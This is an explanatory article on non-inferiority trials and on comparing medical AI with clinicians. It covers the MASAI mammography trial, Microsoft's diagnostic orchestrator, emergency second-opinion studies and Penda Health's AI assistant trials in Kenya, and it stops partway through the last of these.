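A hospital may want an AI tool because it saves work, even if it finds no more disease than the staff already do. The hospital then needs to know that patients won't come to more harm than they do now. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, because chance always leaves some uncertainty about the difference. A non-inferiority trial instead tests whether the new method, if it is worse than the comparator, is worse by less than a set amount, called the margin.

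In European breast screening programs, for example, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and they still miss some tumors. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), these cancers are often harder to treat than those found at screening. If interval cancers become more common after a program gives some of the reading to AI, the change has probably harmed women.

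### The hypotheses and the confidence interval

Let R be the risk ratio, which is the rate of interval cancer with AI divided by the rate without it. An R of 1 means no difference, and an R of 1.10 means 10% more interval cancers with AI. If the investigators choose a margin of 20%, the two hypotheses are:

Null hypothesis: R ≥ 1.20 (the AI is worse by 20% or more)

Alternative hypothesis: R < 1.20 (the AI is better, equal, or worse by less than 20%)

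The null hypothesis in a non-inferiority trial is that the AI is unacceptably worse than current care, rather than the usual one that the two don't differ. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to introduce the AI.

The investigators estimate R and calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. If the upper end of the interval is below 1.20, they reject the null hypothesis and call the AI non-inferior. A tool whose true ratio is exactly 1.20 has a 2.5% chance of passing this test. The table applies the rule to four invented results.

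| Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Statistically significant difference? | Non-inferior with a 20% margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 (0.52–2.78) | No | No |
| 1.00 (0.87–1.15) | No | Yes |
| 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | Yes, the AI is worse | Yes |
| 0.85 (0.75–0.96) | Yes, the AI is better | Yes |

The first row could come from a trial with 10,000 women in each group, 12 interval cancers with AI and 10 without. Its investigators could truthfully report "no significant difference," but the data are consistent with anything from half as many interval cancers with AI to nearly three times as many. A small enough trial will almost never find a significant difference, however bad the tool is. Investigators can't fix this by choosing a margin afterward, so a trial that set none in advance, such as one of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics, can't establish non-inferiority.

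In the third row, the AI is non-inferior but still worse than current care. The trial was large enough to show a real loss of between 2% and 14%, and that whole range is within the margin. "Non-inferior" therefore does not mean "just as good", and such losses could add up if this tool became the comparator for the next one.

### How many patients a trial needs

For a risk ratio, a standard approximation of the number of patients needed in each group is

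n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(1 − a)/a + (1 − c)/c] / (ln 1.20 − ln R)²

Here c is the expected rate of interval cancer under the comparator, a is the expected rate with AI, R is a/c, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 comes from setting the trial's chance of success at 80%.

Suppose 1.76 women per 1,000 have an interval cancer under usual care and the AI makes no difference. Then a and c are both 0.00176, the part in square brackets is about 1,134, and ln R is 0. The top of the formula is about 8,890 and the bottom is 0.0332, so each group needs about 268,000 women. Halving the margin to 10% raises the number needed in each group to about 980,000.

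The trial can be much smaller if the tool is better than the comparator. If the AI prevents a fifth of interval cancers, about 61,000 women per group are enough. The success of a modest-sized non-inferiority trial therefore often depends on the new method being an improvement.

### Choosing the margin

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), its guidance for drug trials, recommends choosing the margin in two steps. Investigators first estimate M1, the comparator's whole effect relative to a placebo. To be cautious, they normally use the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. A new drug that is worse than the comparator by all of M1 may have no effect at all. Investigators then use clinical judgment to decide how much of the comparator's effect it would be acceptable to lose. This amount, M2, becomes the margin and can't exceed M1.

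The FDA's example is tenecteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, which was compared with alteplase. The evidence suggested that alteplase reduced deaths by at least 22%, to no more than 0.78 times the rate on placebo. Tenecteplase had to keep at least half of that benefit, so its death rate could be no more than 0.89 times the rate on placebo. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives the margin: the death rate on tenecteplase could be at most 1.14 times the rate on alteplase. In the trial, the upper limit of the confidence interval for that ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

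For an earlier drug of this type, the margin was an absolute difference of 1.05 deaths per 100 patients. The FDA switched to ratios because heart attack deaths were falling. When fewer patients die, any drug has fewer deaths to prevent, so a fixed margin could eventually be larger than the comparator's whole benefit.

ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups that the FDA publishes, sets a similar limit. The margin can't be larger than the smallest effect the comparator would reliably have in the planned trial.

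These documents cover drugs, but M1 has a counterpart in breast screening. If AI allows one radiologist to do the work of two, the counterpart is the benefit the second radiologist provides. Suppose that removing the second radiologist without adding AI would raise interval cancers by 15%. Software that did nothing would then have a true ratio of 1.15, which is within a 20% margin, so it would probably pass a large enough trial.

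The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft revision of Europe's rules, and its public consultation closed in May 2026. It distinguishes showing that a treatment works at all from showing that it isn't much worse than the comparator, two aims that people often confuse. For the second aim, the comparator should usually be the best available treatment, and investigators have to explain what the loss of benefit they would tolerate, called the margin, would mean for patients. Keeping half the comparator's effect isn't enough to justify a margin, because half of a very large benefit can still be a great deal to lose. If no feasible trial could rule out an important loss, EMA wants investigators to say so instead of picking a margin they can achieve.

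### When a trial can't detect a difference

Suppose a hospital compares a new AI sepsis alert with its existing one during a winter when the wards are too short of staff to respond to either. Deaths will be about the same in both groups, so with enough patients the AI will pass as non-inferior even if its alerts are worse. Such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if there is one. A result that one method is better shows that the trial could detect a difference, but a result that the two are similar does not.

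Investigators therefore have to rely partly on evidence from outside the trial. They assume constancy, meaning that the comparator works as well as it did in the studies that established its value. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients took few other drugs. Patients now take several newer drugs as well, so ACE inhibitors may not add as much. In screening, constancy could fail if overworked radiologists read faster than those in earlier studies. An AI that matched them would then be matching a weaker comparator than the investigators assumed.

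Poor adherence can also make two groups look alike. Suppose an AI tool raises missed diagnoses by 30% when clinicians follow it, but they follow it for only half of the patients in the AI group. If those patients are typical, the group has about 15% more missed diagnoses than the comparison group, which is within a 20% margin. In a trial meant to show a benefit, poor adherence would make the tool look less useful, so its developer has a strong reason to prevent it, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help a harmful tool pass.

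One remedy is to analyze only the patients whose care followed the protocol. In 2000, European regulators gave this analysis and the analysis of all patients "equal importance," according to slides from EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians. EMA's draft now advises against using the protocol-only analysis by default. In an AI trial, clinicians are most likely to ignore the tool when its advice is plainly wrong, so excluding the patients for whom they ignored it would remove many of its worst errors from the analysis.

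The diluted result describes fairly well what would happen to patients elsewhere if their clinicians also ignored the tool half the time, but it is a poor guide for a hospital whose staff follow the tool's suggestions.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in the Swedish national screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the comparator, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Another 172 women declined to take part (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025).

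In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. After reading the images, they turned on marks that showed where the software had found something suspicious. The radiologists, not the software, decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

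The main outcome was the rate of interval cancer, with a non-inferiority margin of 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the screening results from 2025.

| Outcome | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
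|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, AI-supported screening was non-inferior. It also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

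The comparison group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% margin allows for 0.35 more per 1,000, or 35 more in a program that screens 100,000. The trial narrowly ruled out a rise that large, because its upper limit of 1.18 corresponds to about 0.32 more per 1,000. By the method the investigators used for their other ratios, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, above the 20% margin, and the trial would have failed.

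The result was so close because interval cancers are rare. If AI-supported screening and double reading had been equal, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing non-inferiority. For an 80% chance, the AI would have had to prevent nearly a quarter of interval cancers. The best estimate is that the AI was 12% better, so the narrow pass is not a sign that it was nearly 20% worse.

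But the trial doesn't establish that improvement either. A press release republished by ecancer says that AI-supported mammography reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The AI-supported group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

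The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening is stronger. They found 29% more, with a confidence interval of 9% to 51%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had been less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the ratio of cancers found was then 1.2, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.5, and that the difference just missed statistical significance. The investigators concluded that detection hadn't declined. They were right because the interval left little room for a decline. The lack of a significant difference wouldn't have shown this on its own.

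Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, since some would never have caused trouble. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumors, so most of the extra ones would probably have surfaced later or not at all. Some of the gap could be chance. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the extra cancers were invasive and that AI didn't increase detection of the lowest-grade tumors confined to the milk ducts, which suggests many of the extra detections were useful. If so, the next rounds of screening should find fewer advanced cancers in the AI group.

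The gain in sensitivity should be interpreted with the same caution. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338/420 (80.5%) for the AI group and 262/355 (73.8%) for the other group. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but had as many interval cancers as the other group, 93 instead of 82, its sensitivity would have been 338/431 (78.4%). More than two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

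Poor adherence doesn't explain the result. Fewer than 1% of women in either group got the other group's kind of reading, mostly because the software failed to produce a score. The comparator also doesn't seem to have been unusually weak. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening, which also uses two readers, detected between 69.9% and 71.7% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, slightly less than the 73.8% in MASAI's comparison group. The two programs differ in other ways, so this is only a rough check on constancy.

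Radiologists often overruled the software. The investigators had told them to recall women in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. MASAI therefore tested the software together with radiologists who were willing to disagree with it. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms.

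### Where one radiologist reads each scan

In the United States and many other places, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. MASAI had no comparison group read this way, so it can't show directly what AI would change there. The saving in work would disappear, because a clinic with one reader per scan that adopted the Swedish arrangement would need a second reader for about 7% of its mammograms.

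The effect on patients might be better than in Sweden, because the comparator would be weaker. Suppose one radiologist leaves 10% more interval cancers than two do. Dividing MASAI's ratio of 0.88 by 1.10 gives 0.80 for AI-supported screening against a single radiologist, with an interval of about 0.59 to 1.07 if the 10% is exact. Like the FDA's comparison of tenecteplase with placebo, this comparison is indirect and depends on constancy. Sweden's radiologists recall about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. Radiologists who recall many more might use the same scores differently.

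A trial with three groups would answer the question directly by comparing two radiologists, one radiologist alone, and one or two radiologists with AI. EMA considers three-group designs the best scientifically but often hard to justify, because some patients go without care known to be effective. Few Swedish women would want to be in the group with only one radiologist. Where a single radiologist is usual care, investigators could add AI for half the women. They should probably test whether AI is better, not whether it is non-inferior, because a clinic has little reason to buy software that neither saves work nor improves results.

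MASAI provides even less evidence about clinics with no radiologist, so an autonomous system would need its own trial. Jessie Gommers, the final paper's first author, said in the press release that the trial doesn't support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist still reads every scan.

### Other mammography studies

When MASAI published its final results, no other randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Other studies differ in their design and in what they use AI for. Hernström and colleagues discuss the first three in this table. The last, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, is a randomized trial of MRI scans for women whom AI has selected.

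| Study | Arrangement with AI | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 55,581 women | One radiologist plus AI, with a consensus meeting for flagged scans | Two radiologists reading the same scans | About 4–5% more cancers found |
| Hungary, 15,953 women | Two radiologists plus AI, in live use | Two radiologists reading the same scans | About 4–5% more cancers found |
| Spain, 11,998 women | Two radiologists, both with AI | Two radiologists, for similar women screened earlier | 8.1 cancers found per 1,000 (mammograms only), against 5.7 |
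| ScreenTrustMRI, Sweden | MRI for women with a clear mammogram but a high AI score | No MRI, for women with equally high scores | Main outcome is advanced cancer |

Like MASAI, the first three studies compared AI with two radiologists, but their main outcome was different. In the Swedish study, each woman's scan went through both procedures. If the AI procedure missed a cancer that the two radiologists found, doctors treated it, so nobody could see whether it would have become an interval cancer. The Hungarian and Spanish studies kept both radiologists, so they provide no evidence that a screening program can safely reduce the reading radiologists do. The Spanish study also compared women screened at different times, so other changes could explain some of the difference.

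Margins for different outcomes aren't comparable either. In MASAI, a 20% margin for interval cancers allowed 0.35 more per 1,000 women. A margin of 20% of the cancers found at screening would have allowed the AI to find 1.0 fewer per 1,000, nearly three times what the actual margin allowed. If every undetected tumor became an interval cancer, a trial of detection would have needed a margin of about 7% to match the actual one. In ScreenTrustMRI, everyone in the comparison group has already had the usual mammogram, so the aim is to find out whether adding an MRI helps. That requires an ordinary test of benefit, with no margin.

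*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says that MASAI's results confirm a role for AI-supported reading. It also cites nonrandomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. The agreement between these studies and MASAI is reassuring for programs that already have two radiologists read each scan. But none of the studies, including MASAI, shows what AI would do for women whose scans would otherwise be read only once or not at all.

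### Who should decide how much loss is acceptable

*Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial's registry entry, justifies the 20% margin by "the interplay of number of interval cancers and workload." In other words, the investigators would accept some additional interval cancers in return for less reading. Regulators disagree about this reasoning, at least for drugs. The FDA allows a wider margin if the new treatment has another important advantage. EMA's draft says that investigators shouldn't widen the margin because of advantages they merely expect. Once the trial has confirmed those advantages, investigators should weigh them against any loss.

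AI reduced the number of readings per 1,000 women by about 920, from 2,075 to 1,155. At the limit of the margin, a program would accept 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women in exchange for this reduction, or one more for about every 2,600 readings avoided. Most of the trial's radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, so 2,600 readings is about half a year's screening work for one of them.

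Radiologists are well placed to judge what half a year of their time is worth, but they don't bear the risk. The women received information about the trial with their invitations and could opt out, and the ethics authority waived written consent. Very few opted out, but that doesn't show that the others would have agreed to a 20% margin if asked.

Some statisticians would rather keep such judgments out of the margin. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance, EFSPI called the choice of M2 subjective and proposed that a new drug should only have to meet M1. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the FDA didn't provide a new definition in the final version. But using M1 alone would still involve a judgment about acceptable loss, because it would mean accepting the loss of nearly all the comparator's benefit, which in screening could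 be the whole benefit of the second radiologist.

It also matters how the program uses the time AI saves. In a program that screens 100,000 women, AI would save 92,000 readings. If a shortage of radiologists had left other women with no screening as their usual care, that time would be enough to read mammograms for about 80,000 of them with AI support. At five cancers per 1,000 women, screening would find about 400 cancers among them, far more than the 35 additional interval cancers that the margin allows. If the health service instead uses the saving to cut its budget, the original 100,000 women run the same risk and may not benefit.

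A screening authority is better placed than the investigators to make this decision, because it can commit the saved time to patients. It should set the margin before the trial, together with women who use the program, and state it as a number such as 35 per 100,000 instead of a percentage. The EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives about what loss is acceptable, especially where clinical evidence is sparse.

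Authorities elsewhere can apply their own margin to the published confidence interval instead of adopting the Swedish one. The interval's upper limit in MASAI is an 18% rise in interval cancers, so the trial hasn't ruled out an unacceptable rise for an authority that would accept at most 10%.

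## Which clinicians the AI is compared with

The comparison group in the MASAI trial was the screening program's own radiologists doing their normal work. In many of the studies that lead to headlines about AI beating doctors, researchers instead recruit some clinicians, give them a set of cases and compare their average score with the AI's. "Better than the average clinician" then means better than the average score of those clinicians, on those cases, under the conditions the researchers chose. The same AI might do worse than other clinicians, or than the same ones working in their own clinics.

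### What raises or lowers the clinicians' score

How harmful an AI appears depends partly on which clinicians it is compared with. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared an AI agent called MIRA with two groups of physicians. The first group was four board-certified physicians at a German university hospital, with 7 to 11 years in practice. The second was four residents (doctors still training in a specialty), one of whom had only just passed the licensing exam, plus a radiologist with 12 years' experience and a blood and cancer specialist with 15. The second group averages just under six years' experience, but nobody in it has more than 5 and fewer than 12, so an AI that performs better than the group's average could still perform worse than its specialists.

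All ten physicians worked under the same conditions as MIRA. This is a good way to test who reasons better from a given set of facts, but identical conditions can still favor one side. Doctors normally look things up, ask a colleague and watch how the patient moves and breathes, so they lose much more than a language model does when a case arrives as text.

The mix of cases can change whether a clinician or an AI is more accurate overall. Suppose a generalist correctly diagnoses 95% of ordinary cases and 35% of puzzling ones, while an AI correctly diagnoses 93% and 80%. If half the test cases are puzzling, the AI is more accurate, at 86.5% to the generalist's 65%. In a practice where only one patient in 50 has a puzzling illness, the generalist is more accurate, at 93.8% to the AI's 92.7%.

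Time and pay can raise or lower a doctor's score. A doctor who earns a flat fee per case, with no real patient at risk, has a reason to stop early. But she also isn't interrupted by a pager, and may do better than she would at the end of a night shift.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has a language model play a panel of five doctors, who propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge the leading diagnosis, object to needless expense and check for mistakes. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026.

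Each case starts with a short summary, such as one describing a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil haven't cleared up with antibiotics. The doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers, but reveals a finding only on request. If a requested test isn't in the file, the model makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

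In the 2025 version, 21 American and British generalists got about 20% of the diagnoses right. They had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Banning search engines is partly justified, since the journal has published the answers. The cases could also have been in an AI's training data, so Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent ones while developing the system.

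Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that the *Science* paper includes generalists who could use textbooks and the internet. They scored 36.1%, compared with 22% for generalists without references and 83.2% for MAI-DxO. The headline of *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) fits only the comparison with generalists who had no references. MAI-DxO was about 2.3 times as accurate as the generalists who had them.

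The researchers also built cases from 325 emergency patients admitted to a hospital. Generalists scored 46.8% on these cases and MAI-DxO scored 80.3%. The AI's score is nearly the same on both sets of cases, but its lead is 61 percentage points over doctors without references on the journal's cases and about 34 on the emergency cases.

Even the smaller lead is very large, and the AI didn't get it by ordering more tests. In the 2025 version, the doctors' visits and tests cost an average of $2,963 per case, while one configuration of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at $2,397. The simulated panel isn't the main reason for the lead either. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the journal's cases with only a short prompt, according to a Ukrainian article on the *Science* paper (Sizov, 2026). With the newer GPT-5.5, the panel raised accuracy from 72% to nearly 87% on those cases but made no real difference on the emergency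 cases, where the model scored about 85% with or without it.

The generalists with references are a reasonable stand-in for a doctor in a remote practice who has the internet but nobody to ask. They don't represent usual care for illnesses this strange, because a generalist would normally refer the patient. Sizov notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and neither took part. The correct answers come from the journal's accounts of how doctors solved the cases, so the test couldn't include unsolved cases, and the original teams would score close to 100%, however long they took.

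There is still a good argument for testing generalists. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a rare tumor in a newborn, and no single specialist covers all of them. Patients also often see a generalist first, and one who doesn't suspect a rare disease may not know which specialist to call.

### Second opinions in an emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues used the records of real emergency patients to compare second opinions from OpenAI's o1 model with those of attending physicians, who have finished their training and can practice unsupervised. They compared these opinions at three points: triage, when staff decide how urgently a new arrival needs care; a physician's first evaluation; and admission to the hospital or intensive care. Their paper appeared in *Science* in 2026, after an earlier version called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning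 tasks* (2024).

At triage, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians, according to a *Science* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. According to The Slop, a small news site, the range reflects two attending physicians, and the records came from 76 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. That is about 51 of the 76 cases for o1, 42 for one physician and 38 for the other. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, suggests that second opinions from AI may be especially useful early on, when little information is available.

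With 76 patients, chance could easily move each score by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Adding patients would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't show how other doctors perform. The two attendings' scores differed by four patients, nearly half the nine-patient gap between the better attending and o1. Two attendings are too few to represent the average emergency physician or the best ones.

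The clinicians compared with the AI can represent a senior doctor who gives an opinion from the record without meeting the patient. The team at the bedside has more information, such as how hard the patient is struggling to breathe. The AI also depends on that team's work, because a triage nurse has already chosen which of the patient's complaints to write down.

Microsoft's next study should come closer to usual care. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will get their normal treatment, and those who consent will also interact with MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the doctors.

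### Ten doctors and one AI

A mean does not show how much clinicians differ. Suppose ten doctors each see 100 patients a year with the same serious disease. The patients are equally hard to diagnose, and an AI would detect the disease in 84 of every 100.

| Doctor | Patients the doctor finds | Patients the AI finds | Change if the AI replaces the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 84 | −10 |
| B | 91 | 84 | −7 |
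| C | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| D | 83 | 84 | +1 |
| E | 82 | 84 | +2 |
| F | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| G | 78 | 84 | +6 |
| H | 76 | 84 | +8 |
| I | 70 | 84 | +14 |
| J | 68 | 84 | +16 |
| All ten | 810 | 840 | +30 |

The doctors' mean and median are both 81, so the AI is better than the average clinician and also the median clinician, the comparator that the FDA has suggested. If the AI replaces all ten doctors, the patients of A, B and C lose 21 diagnoses and the patients of the other seven gain 51, for a net gain of 30. A hospital that could identify those seven doctors and replaced only them would gain the 51 diagnoses without losing the 21.

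The AI scores above the doctors' mean only because I and J lower it. The other eight doctors average 84, the same as the AI, so a hospital that could train I and J to 84 would do as well as one that replaced all ten with the AI. If A, B and C work at a teaching hospital and I and J at a rural clinic, replacing all ten would help the rural patients and harm those at the teaching hospital.

Small samples make the comparison unreliable. If researchers had recruited only two of the ten doctors, the AI would have done worse than the pair's mean for 14 of the 45 possible pairs and tied with it for one.

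### AI doesn't help every radiologist equally

When AI assists doctors instead of replacing them, the weakest do not necessarily gain the most. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that weaker readers did not consistently benefit more. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict who would benefit either. The AI's inaccurate predictions had a strong influence and made the radiologists less accurate overall.

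An average gain can therefore hide the fact that some doctors get worse. If AI helps seven of the ten doctors find six more patients each, but leads the other three to find four fewer each, the average rises by three. The hospital might report a success even though those three doctors missed 12 patients they would have diagnosed without the tool. To prevent this, the hospital would have to measure each doctor's results with and without the tool. Giving it only to junior staff wouldn't be enough, since seniority may not show who benefits.

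### AI alone, clinician alone, or both

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, call the contest between AI and doctors "the wrong question for healthcare's future." It is a reasonable question for a health service considering autonomous AI, but a hospital that wants to give its doctors an AI assistant needs a different comparison. The table shows invented results for 100 patients with a disease.

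| Comparison | Decision it informs | Patients found |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against clinician alone | Whether AI could take over the task | 88 against 80 |
| Clinician with AI against clinician alone | Whether to give clinicians the tool | 85 against 80 |
| Clinician with AI against AI alone | Whether a clinician should review the AI's output | 85 against 88 |

With these figures, clinicians who review the AI's output make five more diagnoses than clinicians without it, but three fewer than the AI alone. In the NOHARM physician study, AI alone also did best, followed by physicians with AI and then physicians without it, though access to AI didn't help physicians in the earlier trial that Abdelqader and colleagues cite.

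The main results of the Microsoft and emergency department studies compare AI alone with clinicians alone. epocrates nevertheless concludes that such models may now provide high-quality second opinions, though it recommends treating them as adjuncts until prospective studies confirm their value. The benefit of a second opinion depends on whether the doctor can tell when it is right.

At triage, o1 scored 67% and the better attending 55%, but an attending using o1 could do better or worse than either, depending on whose answer they chose when the two disagreed. Suppose that both were right about 45 of 100 patients, only o1 about 22, only the attending about 10, and neither about the other 23. These numbers match the scores, but the overlap is invented. An attending who always recognized the better answer would reach 77%. One who always deferred to o1 would get 67%, and one who chose at random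 whenever they disagreed would average 61%. An attending who switched to o1's answer only when it was wrong would fall to 45%, which is worse than working without o1. Only a study of clinicians using the AI can show which of these is closest to what happens.

Such a study also has to let the clinicians without AI use their normal references. The generalists in Microsoft's study scored 14 percentage points higher with textbooks and the internet than without them. If one group gets an AI tool and the other gets nothing, researchers may credit the AI with an improvement that a search engine would have produced.

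A test in which AI alone outscores a clinician with AI may cover only part of the clinician's job. She might notice that the record belongs to another patient, or that the patient can't swallow the tablets the AI recommends. Her score with the AI might also improve with training, since the physicians in the NOHARM study left out many of the model's good suggestions. Before removing her, a hospital should compare the whole service with and without her, including errors she catches that the test doesn't score.

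## What studies of AI in live use found

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI assistant on real patients by giving it to some of its clinicians and not to others. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. The assistant, AI Consult, sends what clinicians enter in a patient's record to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, then shows a colored signal. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to open, and red means there is a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

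Two controlled studies tested the assistant in 2025. Penda and OpenAI ran the first, and researchers from the Kenya Medical Research Institute and elsewhere led the second at Penda's clinics. Each compared the assistant with usual care in the strictest sense, which was care at the same clinics with the same record system but without the AI.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study, which covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the assistant to about half the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the assistant. OpenAI chose the panel, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

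The table gives the reduction in each type of error. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
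| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The assistant did well compared with usual care. Korom and colleagues estimate that it would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. But the same results look alarming if the comparator is a clinician who makes no treatment errors, because nearly 200,000 visits a year would still include one. The standard in negligence law, a competent clinician, is somewhere in between. A low rating from a physician isn't a finding of negligence, and the raters may have expected more of a clinical officer than a court would.

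The ratings also depend on what clinicians wrote down. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the assistant and 490 without it. Some of the reduction in errors could therefore come from better record-keeping, especially in history-taking, where the reduction was largest. The raters often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 depending on the type of error.

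When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than patients who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they came for. An assistant that reduces needless antibiotic prescribing could therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

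Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Korom and colleagues found no case where the assistant's advice had actively caused harm. But in three of the seven, the assistant failed to suggest something safer, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that the patient shouldn't have taken in early pregnancy. Those three patients were no worse off than they would have been under usual care, but they suffered a harm of omission if the comparator is a competent clinician who would have caught the mistake.

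In the first month, clinicians often ignored the assistant's red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Managers then coached the clinicians who had the assistant and showed them how often they left a red warning unresolved compared with their colleagues. The 13% reduction comes from the weeks after that. The study therefore compared clinicians who had both the assistant and coaching with clinicians who had neither, and coaching clinicians about their most common mistakes might have achieved some of the benefit without any AI.

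In 2019 and 2020, Penda added simple decision trees for common conditions to its record system, a cheaper alternative to an AI assistant, and worked on quality in other ways. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to more than 90%. Penda's usual care already includes the benefit of that work. A clinic that has done none of it should compare an AI assistant with decision trees as well as with its current care, because it could adopt the trees instead.

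### More failures, but lower odds of failure

The second study was a randomized trial that used patient outcomes as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and called them after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing the patient's group.

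Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, meaning the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. The published odds ratio is 0.77, which means 23% lower odds with AI.

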